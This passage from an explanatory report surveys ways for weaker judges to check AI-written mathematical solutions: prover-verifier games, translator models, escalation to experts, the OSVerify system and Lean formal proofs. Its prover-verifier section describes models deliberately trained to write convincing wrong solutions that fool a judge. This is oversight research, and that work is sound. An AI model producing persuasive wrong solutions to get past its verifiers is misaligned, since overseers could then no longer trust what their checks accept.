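The proposer's defence helped because it gave the judge an argument it could follow, so developers could also train models to write solutions that weaker judges find easy to check. One method is a prover-verifier game, which Kirchner and colleagues applied to school mathematics in 2024. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller judge estimates how likely each is to be correct. In some rounds, the prover's task is to get the judge to accept a wrong answer. The judge learns from these attempts, and the prover has to learn to write correct solutions that wrong ones can't easily imitate.

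Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, state the goal as two conditions. Completeness means the judge accepts every correct solution the prover writes. Soundness means the judge accepts no wrong solution, no matter how anyone writes it. Soundness is stricter than a TNR of 1 on a test set because it also covers solutions written to deceive.

The original game made models less accurate. Kim and Lee report that Kirchner and colleagues' prover solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. A judge could therefore accept correct solutions from the prover on at most 60 in 100 problems. It would match that by accepting three quarters of the more accurate model's correct solutions. Leaving false acceptances aside, the loss of accuracy is worthwhile only if the judge would otherwise reject more than a quarter of correct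 solutions.

Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. They train a solver to be as accurate as possible, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions in a form the judge can check, without changing the final answer. In its other role, the translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution with a wrong final answer.

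The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed, from the solver's 57.0% to 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. Part of that difference may come from their set-up, which made the prover in the original game write its checkable solution without reasoning first.

The experiment shows that translation preserves accuracy, but not that it reduces false rejections. Kim and Lee used small, old models (Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge) and didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They observed only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. A direct test of false rejections would show the same judge the original and translated versions of correct solutions, much like the paired rendering design.

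Translation can replace unfamiliar wording, and perhaps an unfamiliar method, but it has to keep the conclusion, so a judge that firmly expects a different one may still reject the answer. The training also rewards the translator for keeping the solver's final answer but not its reasoning, so the judge may be checking an argument that the solver never used.

### Sending doubtful answers to an expert

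A weaker judge could decide the easy cases itself and leave the others to a more able judge. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule of this kind in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. The weaker judge scores each answer between 0 and 1, rejects those below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a strong check, such as a human expert.

Their proof assumes that the scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. Rejecting an answer is then a mistake with probability w, and accepting it is a mistake with probability 1 − w. If asking the expert costs 1 and either mistake costs 5, the average costs are

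reject: 5w  accept: 5(1 − w)  ask the expert: 1

It is cheapest to reject below 0.2, accept above 0.8 and ask in between.

This rule doesn't help when the judge is confident and wrong. If GPT-4o had given the correct answer to the puzzle about coloured balls a score of 0.02, the rule would have rejected that answer without a second opinion.

Calibration doesn't prevent this. If 1,000 answers have a score of 0.05, calibration requires only that 50 of them be correct. Those 50 could all use an unfamiliar method, and the rule would reject all of them.

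Kiyani and colleagues' practical algorithm partly fixes the problem. It also sends a small random share of the confident verdicts to the strong check, and adjusts the thresholds when it finds mistakes. If that share were 4%, the expert would see about two of the 50 correct answers. Over time, the algorithm keeps the false rejection and false acceptance rates close to limits the developer chooses, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. In experiments on mathematics and puzzles, it was almost as reliable as sending everything to the strong check, and it used that check far less often.

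However, the limit applies to all correct answers together. If 4% of correct answers use an unfamiliar method, a judge could reject all of them and still meet a 5% limit. To protect unfamiliar answers, a developer would need to find a way to identify them and then set a separate limit for them.

The method also treats the strong check as the truth. An expert who can't follow a correct answer will reject it too, and the algorithm will then learn to reject similar answers. Nor does the theory promise that experts will have little to do. A judge whose scores cluster around 0.5 would send them almost everything. (The limit of half the expert labels that Dorner and colleagues proved is about estimating a model's accuracy, so it doesn't apply to decisions on single answers.)

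### Strictness with a limit on false rejections

When models produce many proofs of open problems, most of them wrong, experts can't read them all, but rejecting the one correct proof could lose a discovery. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recommends a judge that rejects as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping its false rejection rate below a fixed limit, which means maximizing TNR while keeping TPR above, say, 95%.

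The rule comes from Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, who also calculate how many proofs an expert has to read for each correct one that the judge passes on. If p is the share of proofs that are correct, the number is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR)

Suppose one proof in ten is correct and the judge has a TPR of 0.95. The expert reads about seven proofs for each correct one if the judge's TNR is 0.36, and about five if it is 0.58.

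Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, raises TNR by searching for errors and judging them in separate steps. A model first splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A second step classifies each suspected error separately, using the full proof, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify repeats this classification 16 times for each suspected error and rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one of them reaches a threshold.

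This has the same advantage as debate, because checking a particular objection is easier than checking a whole proof. The second step also guards against the false rejections a plain judge would make by treating an unexplained step in a terse proof as a fatal flaw.

The table shows the share of wrong proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, which Nie and colleagues chose because it was too weak to solve many of the problems reliably.

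| Test | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify after training its second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A single verdict from the same model couldn't meet the 5% limit on the Putnam or First Proof problems, because it rejected too many correct proofs and had no threshold to adjust.

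The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same correct proofs on which they report the results. A developer would have to set the threshold on earlier examples, and it might not work as well on new ones. The samples are also small. The First Proof set has 35 correct proofs, so the limit allows one false rejection. A judge that really rejected 10% of correct proofs would still meet that limit about one time in eight.

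Differences in writing style may also explain why training helped so much on the Putnam problems. The correct solutions there were official ones, while AI models wrote the wrong ones. If the training data had a similar split, the system could have learned to tell the two apart by style. Training helped much less on the First Proof problems and not at all on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the correct and the wrong solutions.

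The untrained system could not reject any wrong Putnam proofs without also rejecting a correct one. It must therefore have rated at least one official solution as faulty as the worst wrong proof. After training, it rejected 85.8% of wrong proofs without rejecting any correct ones. The training examples included suspected errors in correct proofs, all labelled as not serious, so the system was trained directly to dismiss mistaken objections.

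OSVerify has also found real errors that other judges missed. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Several leading models checked the proof over twelve rounds and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested how to fix it. Some of the earlier checks had used the newer GPT-6 Astra. This example shows OSVerify avoiding a false acceptance, but it is weak evidence of how the system treats a correct proof by an unusual method. As with escalation, the limit protects such proofs only if the examples used to set the threshold include enough of them.

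### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker tests only whether each step of a proof is valid, so an unfamiliar argument passes as easily as a standard one. In Lean, a widely used system, people or models write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel doesn't estimate how likely a proof is to be correct or compare it with a proof of its own.

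This makes it possible to accept proofs that are too long for a human judge to read. In November 2026, the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Liu reports that the proof appeared as a Lean formalization, said to be about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The kernel can check it without a simpler version or an expert who would have thought of the same method.

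Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. A formal statement that uses this subtraction can therefore mean something different from the same formula in a textbook, and a correct proof of it would then not prove the intended claim.

This has already caused a dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Liu reports that critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whom Liu cites, argue that checking an AI's formal translation doesn't guarantee that the proof in ordinary language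 is correct.

Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking its proof. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes one sentence to state, and many mathematicians know exactly what the statement should be. But a result in a new area may depend on dozens of new definitions, and a weaker judge could again reject a correct formalization because it looks strange, or accept a subtly wrong one.

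Lean also can't confirm a correct proof written in ordinary language until someone translates it into Lean's formal language. If the translation fails, the error may be in the translation rather than the proof. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half were unverified. Within days, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Outside mathematics and software, most answers can't be stated precisely enough for a program like Lean to check.
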